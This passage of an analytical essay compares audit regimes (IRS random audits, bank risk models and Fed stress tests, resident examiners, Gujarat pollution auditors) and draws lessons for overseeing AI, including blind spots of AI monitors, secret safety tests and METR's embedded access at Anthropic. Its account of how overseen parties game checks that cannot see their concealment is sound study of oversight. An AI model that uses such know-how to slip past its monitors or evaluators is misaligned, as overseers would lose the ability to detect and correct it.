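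A mail audit is narrower, so it could teach taxpayers that the IRS doesn't look very hard. Many recipients don't regard it as an audit, and 40% never reply. But this explanation cannot account for why mail audits that began later, after the taxpayer had filed the next return, raised reported tax by 26% in the following year. Beer and colleagues found that differences in the tax issues audited did not explain the contrast between early and late audits either. About half of all mail audits are early, and each loses a small amount on average, about $200 in reported tax over two years. An authority that judged its mail audits only by their low cost and the tax they assessed would not notice this loss.

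## Wealthy taxpayers: evasion that auditors do not recognise

Tax authorities use random audits to learn what their targeted audits miss, but a random audit can reveal only what its auditor can recognise. Random audits mostly missed the evasion of wealthy Americans who hid money in foreign banks or understated the profits of their private businesses. Among the cases involving people and firms, this one comes closest to a capability gap, because general-purpose auditors faced shell companies, bank secrecy and chains of partnerships.

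### What random audits found at the top

The IRS runs its random audits through the National Research Program, which samples high earners at a higher rate. Auditors check each return against reports from employers and banks and against the taxpayer's own records. The agency uses the results to choose later audits and to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay. In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025) analysed 105,167 of these audits for the tax years 2006 to 2013, including 12,003 of people in the top 1%. They count honest mistakes as evasion.

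The auditors found that taxpayers had left out 4.0% of their true income. The rate was between 4% and 5% for most income groups, but only 0.6% for the top 0.01%. If the audits were right, the richest Americans reported their income the most accurately, despite having more opportunity to cheat. Below the top 1%, about 90% of income is wages and pensions, which third parties report to the IRS. In the top 0.01%, about two-thirds comes from private businesses, capital gains and other sources on which the IRS receives much less information.

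The agency's targeted audits contradict this. Between 2007 and 2013 the IRS audited about 17% of the top 0.01% each year and recommended $967 million a year in additional tax. Even if no one else in the group evaded anything, that would be 1.2% of the tax the group owed. The estimate from the random audits was below 0.05%. Estimates for such a small group are imprecise, and chance might explain the difference if the targeted audits caught every evader. But Guyton and colleagues calculate that chance is a very unlikely explanation if the targeted audits caught only half of the evasion, and even half is a generous assumption.

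### Hidden accounts abroad

A crackdown on offshore accounts that began in 2008 allowed a more direct test. Foreign banks handed over records, and the IRS let people who confessed avoid prosecution by paying penalties. Guyton and colleagues matched tax returns to a list of 50,020 people who had confessed and a second list of 31,752 people who first reported an account in a tax haven between 2009 and 2011. Most people on the second list had probably been evading tax too.

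Some of these people had been randomly audited before they came forward. Auditors had checked the foreign-account reporting of 98 people who later confessed and caught fewer than five of them, so the recognition rate d was at most about 4%. For the second list, auditors caught fewer than five in 41 such audits, so d was at most about 10%.

These samples are small and biased towards failed audits, because anyone auditors had caught earlier would have started reporting the account and would not appear on the lists. Guyton and colleagues therefore also looked at the full set of random audits. Almost 7% of the top 0.01% appear on one of the two lists, but random audits found undeclared accounts in a far smaller share of that group. Even 7% understates how many had such accounts, since the people on the second list disclosed only about 12% of the wealth that Americans were hiding in tax havens.

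The failure probably resulted more from a lack of information than a lack of skill. Before tax year 2009, random audits did not specifically check whether people had reported foreign accounts. When auditors started checking, they had little to compare a return with, because foreign banks did not begin reporting to the IRS until 2014. In at least 78% of 178 prosecuted cases, the owner held the money through a shell company, a trust or something similar. A more skilled auditor with the same documents would probably have missed most of these accounts too. One of the most effective tools in the crackdown was the "John Doe" summons, which the IRS can issue only after attesting that it cannot detect the evasion without a court order.

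Choosing taxpayers at random does not solve this problem. Suppose 100 of 1,000 wealthy taxpayers have a hidden account, and auditors recognise 4% of hidden accounts. If the auditors check a random tenth of the taxpayers, they will audit about ten evaders and usually catch none. If they check all 1,000, they will catch about four and conclude that 0.4% of wealthy taxpayers hide accounts, when the true figure is 10%. Random selection makes the sample representative, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but neither brings it closer to 10%. Reck, Risch and Zucman (2021), in *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter*, likewise blame the audit procedures, not the random selection. They point out that most targeted audits of individuals follow the same procedures. The IRS also uses random audits to decide whom to target, which could steer later audits away from the evasion that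 the random audits missed.

### Leaked customer lists

The people on the American lists had chosen to come forward, so they may not be typical of those who hide money. *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman, 2019) used leaked customer data, which the account holders had no chance to influence. The leaks came from HSBC Switzerland, a bank, and Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up shell companies. The researchers matched the names to official wealth records in Norway, Sweden and Denmark, and added data from tax amnesties.

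About half of the wealth in the HSBC and amnesty data belonged to the richest 0.01% of households. Alstadsæter and colleagues applied this distribution to an estimate of Scandinavians' total offshore wealth, and concluded that the richest 0.01% evaded about 25% of the tax they owed. Random audits found that less than 5% was evaded at every level of wealth. The 25% figure is less certain than the distribution, because it also depends on the estimate of total offshore wealth and on the assumption that HSBC's customers resemble those of other banks. But the estimate and the assumption would have to be badly wrong to bring 25% down to 5%.

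### Profits that pass through a business

Guyton and colleagues estimate that taxpayers hid more income through private businesses than in offshore accounts. Partnerships and S corporations, a type of American company, pay no corporate income tax. Their profits "pass through" to the owners, who report them on their own tax returns. If the business understates its profit, an owner can copy its figure correctly onto his return and still pay too little tax.

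Auditors who randomly checked an owner also audited the business in fewer than 4% of cases. They found that owners had failed to report 4.6% of their pass-through income, compared with 36.7% for sole proprietors, whose business accounts are part of the individual return. When the IRS randomly audited 4,515 S corporations directly for 2003 and 2004, it found that they had understated their net income by 19.5%. Audits of the business accounted for only 2.7 points of the owners' 4.6%. If the 19.5% also applied to partnerships and to later years, the random audits of owners caught about a seventh of the income that businesses had failed to report.

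The S corporation audits also appear to have missed evasion. They found only about 5% of income missing among large S corporations with owners in the top 0.1%. The IRS later required businesses to disclose certain "micro-captive" insurance arrangements, in which a firm deducts the premiums it pays to an offshore insurer that its owner also controls. An internal review found that most of the disclosed arrangements were abusive. Participation rose steeply with income, and at the very top almost all participants owned large S corporations, the group that had looked most compliant in the audits. The disclosures date from 2017 to 2020, so they can't show what the earlier audits missed, but they give reason to doubt the 5% figure.

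### Correcting the estimates

To correct the results of the random audits, Guyton and colleagues had to assume how much income people hid and who hid it. For offshore accounts, their central estimate starts from $1,058 billion of American wealth in tax havens in 2007. They assume that owners hid 95% of it and that it earned a taxable return of 6%, which gives about $60 billion of unreported income. For private businesses, they assume that 20% of profits went unreported at every level of income. The low and high estimates vary these assumptions.

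| | Random audits alone | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 1%'s income that is unreported | 2.3% | 5.6% | 9.2% | 14.9% |
| Top 1%'s share of all unreported income | 11.4% | 20.7% | 33.0% | 44.2% |
| Top 0.01%'s share of all unreported income | 0.6% | 2.1% | 7.5% | 14.5% |
| Top 1%'s share of all income | 19.8% | 20.1% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

Total unreported income rises by only 11 to 29%, so the error would look modest to an official who checked only the national total. For the top 0.01%, however, the central estimate of the unreported share is more than ten times the estimate based on audits.

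Guyton and colleagues used the Scandinavian leaks to decide how concentrated offshore wealth was, so the leaks can't independently confirm these figures. A better check came later, from the reports that foreign banks now send to the IRS. From 2015 to 2018, the top 0.01% owned about 33% of the wealth that individuals and partnerships held in havens. The central estimate had assumed about 36%, and the low estimate 23%. The central assumption was therefore close to the later figure, though the crackdown may have changed who kept money abroad. No one has tested the assumptions about private businesses in a comparable way.

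### The dispute over the top 1%

Estimates of how much income the rich conceal also matter in a debate about American inequality. *Income Inequality in the United States* (Auten and Splinter, 2024) finds that top income shares have risen less since 1980 than other studies of tax data suggest. The best known of those studies is by Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, who also co-wrote the work on random audits. In 2021 Auten and Splinter circulated a comment arguing that that work's central estimates exaggerated evasion at the top. According to Reck and colleagues, the comment did not dispute that random audits substantially undercount evasion through offshore accounts and private businesses.

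Much of the disagreement concerned the official adjustment for unreported income that auditors miss. The most thorough auditors find about three times as much unreported income as average ones. The IRS estimates what it would have found if every auditor were as thorough as the best, which raises its estimate of unreported income from about 4% of all income to about 11%. An early version of the study by Guyton and colleagues spread this extra income across taxpayers by multiplying the amounts that auditors had found. Auten and Splinter objected that a taxpayer with a large detected amount has probably already had a thorough auditor, so multiplying that amount attributes too much evasion to the top of the income distribution.

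Reck and colleagues accept that this happens but argue that the opposite error also occurs. In their example, 10% of auditors find all evasion and 90% find a fifth of it. On average they find 28%, so the multiplier is 3.6. That is too high for people who met a thorough auditor, whose multiplier should be 1, and too low for everyone else, whose multiplier should be 5. It is not obvious which error matters more among the rich. Reck and colleagues tested Auten and Splinter's proposal to give smaller multipliers to larger detected amounts. Estimated evasion by the top 1% fell when they applied these multipliers to total income, but stayed about the same or rose when they treated each type of income separately.

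Auten and Splinter also thought that private businesses hid closer to 15% than 20% of their profits. The reply is more convincing on this point. An earlier IRS analysis of the S corporation audits had reported 12 to 16%, but it divided unreported income by a total that added losses to profits instead of subtracting them. If one firm earns $100, another loses $20 and together they hide $16, that method gives 13%, while dividing by their net income of $80 gives 20%. Reck and colleagues recalculated the rate from the same audits and got 19%.

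The estimates have since come down. In the 2021 version, Guyton and colleagues estimated that people in the top 1% failed to report 21% of their income, according to the EU Tax Observatory's *Tax evasion by individuals*. The 2025 version distributes the official adjustment differently, and its central estimate is 17%. Guyton and colleagues now stress how uncertain the estimates are. Changing only how they distribute the adjustment moves the estimated underreporting rate for the top 0.1% by about 10 percentage points.

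The adjustment also assumes that some auditors find everything, and changing how it is distributed doesn't remove that limitation. If even the best auditor cannot see a Swiss bank account, comparing auditors with each other won't reveal it. Likewise, estimating what a weak AI monitor misses by comparing it with the best monitor available would leave out anything the best monitor also misses.

This also weakens an argument that Splinter made in a reply published in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023). He noted that both sides agree that, according to the audit data, adding unreported income hardly changes the top 1%'s share, yet his opponents' method raised that share by about 1.5 percentage points. This conflict counts against their method only if audits detect evasion by the rich as well as they detect everyone else's. Iselin and Reck (2024),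 in a comment on Auten and Splinter's article, argue that an assumption about detection drives its results, because random audits never observe about two-thirds of the unreported income in the estimates.

Auten and Splinter attribute about 18% of unreported income to the top 1%. Guyton and colleagues, with the official adjustment included, put the share between 22 and 39%. A later paper by Iselin and Reck, whose abstract appeared on TaxProf Blog, reports results that mostly fall between earlier estimates. It finds that counting misreported income changes the growth in the top 1%'s share of taxable income between 1962 and 2019 by −0.1 to +0.8 percentage points, compared with −0.7 under Auten and Splinter's approach and +1.0 under that of Piketty, Saez and Zucman.

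Evasion is a small part of the inequality dispute. In their comment on Auten and Splinter's article, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026) calculate that it explains only 5% of the gap between the two sides' estimates of how much the top 1%'s share has grown since 1979. They attribute 41% to disagreement about legally tax-exempt business income.

### Why the rich pay for concealment

Guyton and colleagues explain the pattern by letting taxpayers in the standard model of tax evasion pay a fixed cost to make detection less likely. This is a defensive action, like the fish sellers' coolers, but it is worth the cost only to someone with a lot of tax to evade.

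Suppose concealment costs $50,000 in fees and cuts the chance that an audit finds the evasion from 80% to 10%, and that people who are caught pay twice the tax they evaded. At an audit rate of 17%, the actual rate for the top 0.01%, concealment saves an average of 0.17 × 0.7 × 2, or about 24 cents, per dollar of evaded tax. It is therefore worth the fees for anyone evading more than about $210,000 in tax. At an audit rate of 1%, that threshold is about $3.6 million. More frequent audits therefore push more people into concealment if the auditors can't see through it. The model fits the evidence that offshore accounts and abusive business schemes are concentrated at the top, but that evidence doesn't show how much of the concentration is due to audit rates rather than wealth alone.

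### Partnerships and the return on skill

Partnerships are especially difficult to audit because they can own each other. An auditor may have to follow income through several partnerships, trusts and companies to find the person who owes the tax. About 15% of partnership income flows in circles within these networks. Partners can also divide income among themselves flexibly, for instance by giving more to the partner with the lowest tax rate.

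The IRS very rarely audits partnerships and S corporations. In 2019 it audited about 0.05% of them, a rate that had fallen by more than 80% since 2011, compared with 0.37% of people with incomes below $25,000. Yet pass-through businesses had grown from 11% to 36% of the top 1%'s income since the 1980s. The last random audits of partnerships, in 1982, found that 26% of income was unreported, and there is no recent estimate from a representative sample. In 2024 the IRS announced new teams and guidance to stop partnerships from using certain transactions that had no economic substance. But Piketty and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that it was still not possible to fully trace who ultimately owns partnerships.

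Even when an auditor finds a suspicious arrangement, its legality is often unclear. Guyton and colleagues cite a 2023 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, on how disputes with partnerships can take years and strain the IRS's resources. Individuals in the top 0.01% contest more than half of the additional tax that auditors recommend, compared with 10 to 20% for the bottom 90%. For such arrangements, d depends both on whether an auditor notices them and on whether the IRS can win the dispute.

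Audits of complicated structures still pay well. Guyton and colleagues cite a 2024 study estimating that the IRS gains $20 for every dollar it spends auditing partnerships with several layers of ownership, and $10 for simple ones. Both figures are averages for partnerships the IRS chose to audit, so the next audit might yield less. The threefold difference between thorough and average auditors suggests that individual skill matters too. Some of that difference may come from overly aggressive auditors, because the figures are based on what auditors recommended before any appeal.

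These returns come from evasion that auditors were able to find, and an agency may respond quite differently to evasion that is very expensive to find. In a second model, Guyton and colleagues give the IRS a fixed budget to divide between high-income and low-income taxpayers. When the rich adopt more sophisticated concealment, each dollar recovered from them costs more, so the agency does best to audit fewer of them. It may even audit more low-income people instead. Concealment would then lower both the recognition rate and the check rate for the rich.

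## Banks: risk models, stress tests and resident examiners

Tax auditors who cannot follow a chain of partnerships can at least apply a rate fixed by law. Bank supervisors let the largest banks estimate the equivalent of their own tax rate, a number that determines how much capital each bank must hold. Capital is the funding that comes from a bank's owners instead of from depositors and lenders. It absorbs losses first, so a bank with more capital is less likely to fail, but banks consider it expensive and prefer to hold less.

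### Capital rules that rely on the banks' own models

Under Basel I, the first international standard for bank capital, regulators sorted assets into a few broad classes. Every loan to a company in good standing had a risk weight of 100%. With a capital requirement of 8%, a bank therefore needed €80,000 of capital to lend €1 million, however likely the company was to default. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, allowed a bank to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within the next year. A formula then turned a higher estimate into a higher risk weight. Banks designed the models that produced these estimates, and supervisors approved them. Many banks had more than 100 such models, with thousands of parameters.

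The check rate was high because no model could be used without approval, but the recognition rate was a problem. Suppose a bank reports that each borrower in a portfolio has a 0.38% chance of defaulting in a year, when the true chance is 0.5%, so the report is about a quarter too low. Among 1,000 loans, the supervisor would have to distinguish about four expected defaults a year from five, which is not possible. Among 10,000 loans, the expected defaults are 38 and 50, a difference that chance would rarely produce if defaults were independent. But defaults cluster, so the bank can blame a bad year on the economy.

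*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares these estimates with others that banks had no reason to understate. German supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, often after waiting for more data, so for several years a bank's estimates determined its capital requirements for some portfolios but not others. A company that borrowed from two such banks could have one loan in each kind of portfolio, and both banks would estimate its chance of defaulting within a year.

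For the same company in the same year, a bank's estimate of the probability of default was 22 to 29% lower when those estimates determined its capital requirement. At the median estimate of 0.38%, that reduces the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5%. Losses on these loans were similar to or higher than losses on loans where the estimates did not determine capital. An earlier version of the paper, *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig), found that the estimates were also 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. By the researchers' rough calculation, using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

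The financial crisis probably doesn't fully explain the underestimation, though it could have made even an honestly built model underestimate risk. At the same banks, the estimates that had no effect on capital were not biased in this way, and the underestimation continued every year until the data end in 2012, through both a downturn and a recovery. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans in the model-based portfolios, and interest rates predicted defaults better than the reported probabilities did, so the banks probably knew more about the risk than they reported.

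The problem was in new lending. When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimate did not change significantly, so the banks do not seem to have simply lowered their old estimates. But estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by more than estimates for loans made in the year before it, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Behn and colleagues think the reform made the models less accurate by changing the banks' incentives. Loan officers might, for example, have stopped recording unfavourable impressions of a borrower, or lent more to the kind of company whose risk the model underestimated. Neither would have required anyone to falsify an estimate, so a supervisor looking for falsified estimates would have found none.

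Underestimation was worse where banks gained more from it, such as at banks short of capital, and under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar link with capital in the United States. Banks there often share large loans, and regulators collect each bank's estimate of the borrower's default probability. The data cover 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital tended to report lower probabilities than others sharing the same loan. The gap between a low-capital and a high-capital bank reached one percentage point, enough to change the required capital for a typical loan by about a third.

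The link between low capital and optimistic risk estimates held after Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, such as some being generally more optimistic than others. It was concentrated in loans to privately held companies, where a bank has more discretion. Plosser and Santos compared banks' estimates with each other, not with actual defaults, so they can't say whose estimates were right. Some of the banks were also in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital requirements. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, studied nine large American banks and found that their estimates of default probability differed widely, but only a few banks were systematically high or low. Much of the disagreement may therefore be honest.

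Whether banks underestimated risk more for safe or risky borrowers is weak evidence of their motive, because the formula that turns default probabilities into capital requirements can explain either pattern. The formula is steepest for safe borrowers. Behn and colleagues found the most underestimation for these borrowers and explained that a small reduction there saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos found that low-capital banks lowered their estimates more for risky borrowers, and explained it with the same curve, since a bank has to lower a high estimate further to save as much.

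The German study is stronger because it compares the estimates with actual defaults. It shows that a regulator can lose accuracy by relying on a better-informed party, since the new loans were at least as risky as those under the old rules but required less capital. It does not settle whether the reform was a mistake overall, because the banks that adopted it also increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, and Behn and colleagues did not weigh that benefit against the lost safety.

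Basel III, the later revision, still lets banks use their own models but sets a floor on their total risk-weighted assets of 72.5% of what the standard rules would give. The floor limits what a bank can gain from a low estimate, even if the supervisor never recognises that the estimate is too low. Inspecting the models more closely also has a drawback. Leitner and Yilmaz (2019) analyse a bank that can produce several risk models and choose which ones to show its regulator. If the regulator is likely to find the others, the bank produces less information.

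### Stress tests and the case for secrecy

A supervisor can also build its own model. Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses data from large banks about their loans and trading to estimate how much they would lose in a hypothetical recession and how much capital they would have left. It produces these estimates with its own models. The result sets each bank's "stress capital buffer", which is capital it must hold on top of the minimum. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr 2025) describes the first such US test, in 2009, as an improvised attempt to restore confidence in the banks.

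For years the Federal Reserve described its stress-test models only in part and announced a new scenario for each test. If banks knew the models, they could buy whatever assets the models wrongly treated as safe, much as Volkswagen tuned its cars to the published sequence of speeds used in emissions tests. In its 2019 policy review, the Fed acknowledged that disclosure had "significant public benefits", but some of those it consulted warned that banks could reverse-engineer the test.

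Guynn, arguing for openness in the same year, objected that much so-called gaming "is indistinguishable from compliance". He asked whether it is gaming if the speed limit is 75 and everyone drives at 74.9. His example works because the speed limit applies directly to what the police want to control. A bank that sells a risky asset because the model penalises it does become safer, but it could improve its test result just as much by buying an asset whose risk the model misses, which would not make it safer. The case for keeping a model secret is therefore stronger when the model misses more risk.

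*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) argues that secrecy can also do harm, because a bank that can't tell what will pass may avoid investments that would have been good for society. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the regulator's model approves 70% of good investments and mistakenly approves 30% of bad ones. The bank knows which investments are good. It gains 1 from any investment the model approves and takes a loss on any it rejects. The bank has to gamble on the outcome if the model is secret, whereas with a public model it makes exactly those investments that will pass.

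| Bank's loss from a rejection | What it does if the model is secret | What it does if the model is public |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Makes all good and all bad investments | Makes 70% of the good and 30% of the bad |
| 1 | Makes all good investments and no bad ones | Makes 70% of the good and 30% of the bad |
| 4 | Makes no investments | Makes 70% of the good and 30% of the bad |

In the middle row, secrecy works perfectly because a bad investment fails too often to be worth the risk. In the bottom row, failure is so expensive that even a good investment loses money on average (0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5), so the bank becomes too cautious. In the top row, failure costs the bank so little that it makes every investment, good or bad. Publishing the model would at least steer it away from 70% of the bad ones.

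A regulator can correct excessive caution without publishing anything by making the test easier. If the model approved 85% of good investments and 50% of bad ones, the bank in the bottom row would make all the good investments and still avoid the bad ones. But an easier test does nothing about the bank in the top row. Leitner and Williams likewise find that some disclosure can remain the best policy if banks have a high appetite for risk, or if a bank running short of capital does little damage. In an earlier version of the paper, *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2017), they find that secrecy is also the wrong choice if the regulator is uncertain enough about the bank's characteristics, presumably because the regulator then can't judge how easy the test should be.

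A regulator can't tell from the theory which row of the table applies to it. In a summary for a general audience, Leitner and Williams (2020) point to evidence that regulatory uncertainty makes banks lend less, so secrecy has a real downside, but the model doesn't estimate how large it is. The same trade-off could arise with secret safety tests for AI if developers held back harmless products for fear of failing.

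### The Fed publishes its models

The Fed gave up secrecy under legal pressure. In December 2024 it promised to make its stress tests more transparent and their results less volatile (Federal Reserve, *Due to evolving legal landscape*, 2024). Banking groups sued the Fed the same month. On 24 October 2025 the Fed's board issued two proposals. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), one covered the models and a yearly process for public comment on scenarios and material model changes, and the other covered the scenarios for 2026.

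Bowman (2025), the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argued for disclosure in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. She said that secrecy left banks uncertain when they planned their capital and kept the public from scrutinising the stress test. She also argued that secrecy could leave capital requirements out of line with actual risks, and that outside comments on the models would help to correct this.

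Michael Barr, her predecessor in that post, cast the only vote against. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicted that banks would game the published models in three ways:

- They would move into assets whose risk the models underestimate.
- They would adjust their balance sheets temporarily to look safer.
- They would buy hedges that reduce losses in the test but that they could not realistically maintain in a crisis.

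He also expected banks to neglect their own risk management and copy the Fed's models. If many of them then bought the same assets because the models treated those assets favourably, an error in one model could threaten the whole system. He expected banks to complain only about models that overstated their risks, so public comment would gradually lower capital requirements. The decision was also hard to reverse, because the Fed had published the details before anyone could comment on whether it should, and it could not "un-disclose" them.

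The first of these predictions closely resembles what German banks did with their own models, but nobody has measured it for the Fed's test. Barr complained that the proposal accepted that gaming would increase without estimating by how much. His largest figure comes from changes the Fed made to several models at the same time as it published them. For the 2024 and 2025 tests, the new credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion. This increase comes from more lenient models, which the Fed could also have adopted without publishing them. The Fed expected a change to its revenue model to offset most of the increase, but Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely on the industry's own estimates.

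Barr's best precedent is the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that finance American mortgages. Their regulator had to disclose its model in full. In an April 2025 statement (Federal Reserve, 2025), Barr says that the regulator needed more than five years to put the models through public comment and then never updated them. Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?* adds that the tests never exposed the companies' massive capital shortfall, and presents the case as an example of gaming. But the evidence fits a simpler explanation, that the model went out of date. The researchers quoted in the piece give the disclosure requirement as only one possible reason the regulator left the model unchanged.

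In February 2026 the Fed adopted scenarios much like those it had proposed, and kept each bank's buffer unchanged until 2027 so that it could first revise the models in response to comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, dissented again, calling the frozen buffers outdated. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reported that banks' capital fell by less in the June test than in any test since the Fed reformed the system in 2020. Barr had said in October that the proposed scenario was relatively mild, so the result does not show that the banks had become safer. It is also hardly evidence of gaming, because a good result could not lower any bank's buffer that year.

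The Fed finalized the reforms on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). From 2028, it will base each bank's buffer on the average of the bank's last two test results. Bao (2026), in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, says the Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level. Under averaging, a trick that improves one year's result still benefits the bank, by half as much each year but for two years.

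The Fed kept one defence against banks that tailor their trading to a known scenario. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks, and the larger loss will count, so a hedge against one shock helps little if the other does more damage. Banking Dive reported that Barr had preferred to keep the test flexible and set capital requirements for each bank individually. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that had sued, replied that this would abandon the Fed's move towards transparency.

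### Examiners who work inside banks

The largest American banks also have government examiners who work on their premises all year. These examiners can attend meetings, ask staff for documents and notice when a business changes, so they do not depend on a yearly test or on a model the bank has chosen to submit.

There is good evidence that closer supervision makes banks safer. The Fed divides the country into 12 districts, and the largest few banks in each receive more of its supervisors' time than similar banks that rank lower in their own districts. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) uses this difference to compare banks that were alike in size and other respects. The more closely supervised banks had less risky loans and suffered less in downturns, but they did not grow more slowly or earn less. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination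 on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) examines a case where supervision was reduced. In 1983 a regulator of savings banks moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas, and many of the office's staff left. The savings banks it oversaw took more risks and failed more often. Both studies measure how much supervision banks received, and do not compare resident examiners with visiting ones.

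Examiners based permanently at a bank can still miss a problem. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another federal bank regulator, had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase when one of the bank's trading units lost more than $6 billion. According to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a US Senate subcommittee report, the unit had adopted a new risk model that January, halving its reported risk. The regulator did not question the change at the time and, as in Germany, understood the model less well than the bank did.

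Examiners may also come to see things as the bank does, which economists call capture. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. In his 2009 report, staff described colleagues who deferred to the banks, partly because they needed the banks' cooperation to get information. Staff interviewed after the crisis had reason to look for someone to blame, and their accounts can't show how common capture was.

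*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, gives firmer evidence that some examiners are more lenient than others. State and federal agencies take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners, and banks failed more often in states whose examiners were more lenient. The study found no sign that state examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks. They seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. An examiner can therefore be too lenient without a corrupt motive, which makes leniency harder to detect.

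### Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own staff's. It compared the six to resident bank examiners.

The comparison is strongest on access. METR says that when it reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, the company provided internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. But METR largely saw what Anthropic chose to show. Someone with an employee's access can follow up a lead without first asking for the relevant document. However, bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, while METR has access only because Anthropic agreed to it. Six people are also few for a company whose models change every few months. Leitner and Yilmaz's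 theory suggests that staff who know outsiders are reading may also write less down.

METR is freer to publish than a bank examiner. American law makes bank examination reports confidential, and a bank may not release its own supervisory rating. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's published conclusions but cannot veto them. Outsiders can therefore judge METR's work and notice if it becomes too lenient, which they cannot do for a bank examiner. How much they can judge depends on what Anthropic redacts, since the most informative evidence about an AI company may also be the most commercially sensitive.

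US bank regulators can order a bank to change its practices, fine it, remove its managers and restrict its growth, but METR can do none of this to Anthropic. The penalty F in the deterrence condition is only the harm that a critical report does to Anthropic through damage to its reputation, lost customers or attention from governments. The West Virginia University researchers who measured Volkswagen's emissions had no power to punish the company either, and it confessed only once regulators refused to certify its next models. METR also has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic that a bank examiner lacks, because it needs the company's consent to continue. Auditors whom the audited firm hires and pays have the same reason, and a randomized trial has measured how much it distorts their reports.

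## Factories in Gujarat: who pays the auditor and who picks the target

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire and pay a private environmental auditor every year. The state's High Court ordered these audits because government inspections were failing to control pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial in which the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, stopped about half of the participating factories from choosing their own auditor. The same researchers ran a second trial at the same time, partly at the same factories, to see what happens when a lottery decides where government inspectors go.

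### Readings just below the limit

An auditor visited the factory three times a year, measured the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the Board. Auditors could not keep a client for more than three years in a row, and the Board could disqualify anyone who filed a false report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The Board didn't trust the reports and hardly used them.

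The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. A lottery assigned 233 of them to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
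- In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some factories in the ordinary system. They had not warned the auditors, so these re-checks independently measured how auditors normally behaved. The second row of the table combines the researchers' estimates for eight air and water pollutants.

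| | Ordinary system, auditors | Ordinary system, re-checks | Reformed system, auditors | Reformed system, re-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| All readings within the limit | 84.5% | 55.7% | 66.9% | 61.5% |

In the ordinary system, auditors reported almost three-quarters of factories as just meeting the limit for particles, when 59% were over it. They also reported fewer very low readings than the colleges found. Auditors seem to have written down a number slightly under the limit when they hadn't measured anything. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings were falsely within the limit, and the reform cut that by about 80%.

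Most of the gap in the ordinary system must have come from the auditors. Factories knew when the auditor was coming but not when the college was, so they could have caused part of the gap by running their filters for the auditor and switching them off afterwards. But factories in the reformed system also knew the audit dates, and the gap there was only about a fifth as large.

If every violation that auditors reported was real, they reported about 35% of the violations in the ordinary system and 86% in the reformed one. The recognition rate d more than doubled, although the auditors used the same methods and were often the same people. This suggests that they could recognise violations when they had a financial incentive to do so. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Over the two years, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading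 as within the limit if the factory was in the reformed system.

### What honest audits did to pollution

Even with a re-check rate of 20%, an auditor that falsifies many reports will probably have at least one re-checked. If it audits ten factories and each has a 20% chance of a re-check, the chance that none is re-checked is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Under the bonus scheme, bad results from one re-check could also lower its pay for all ten.

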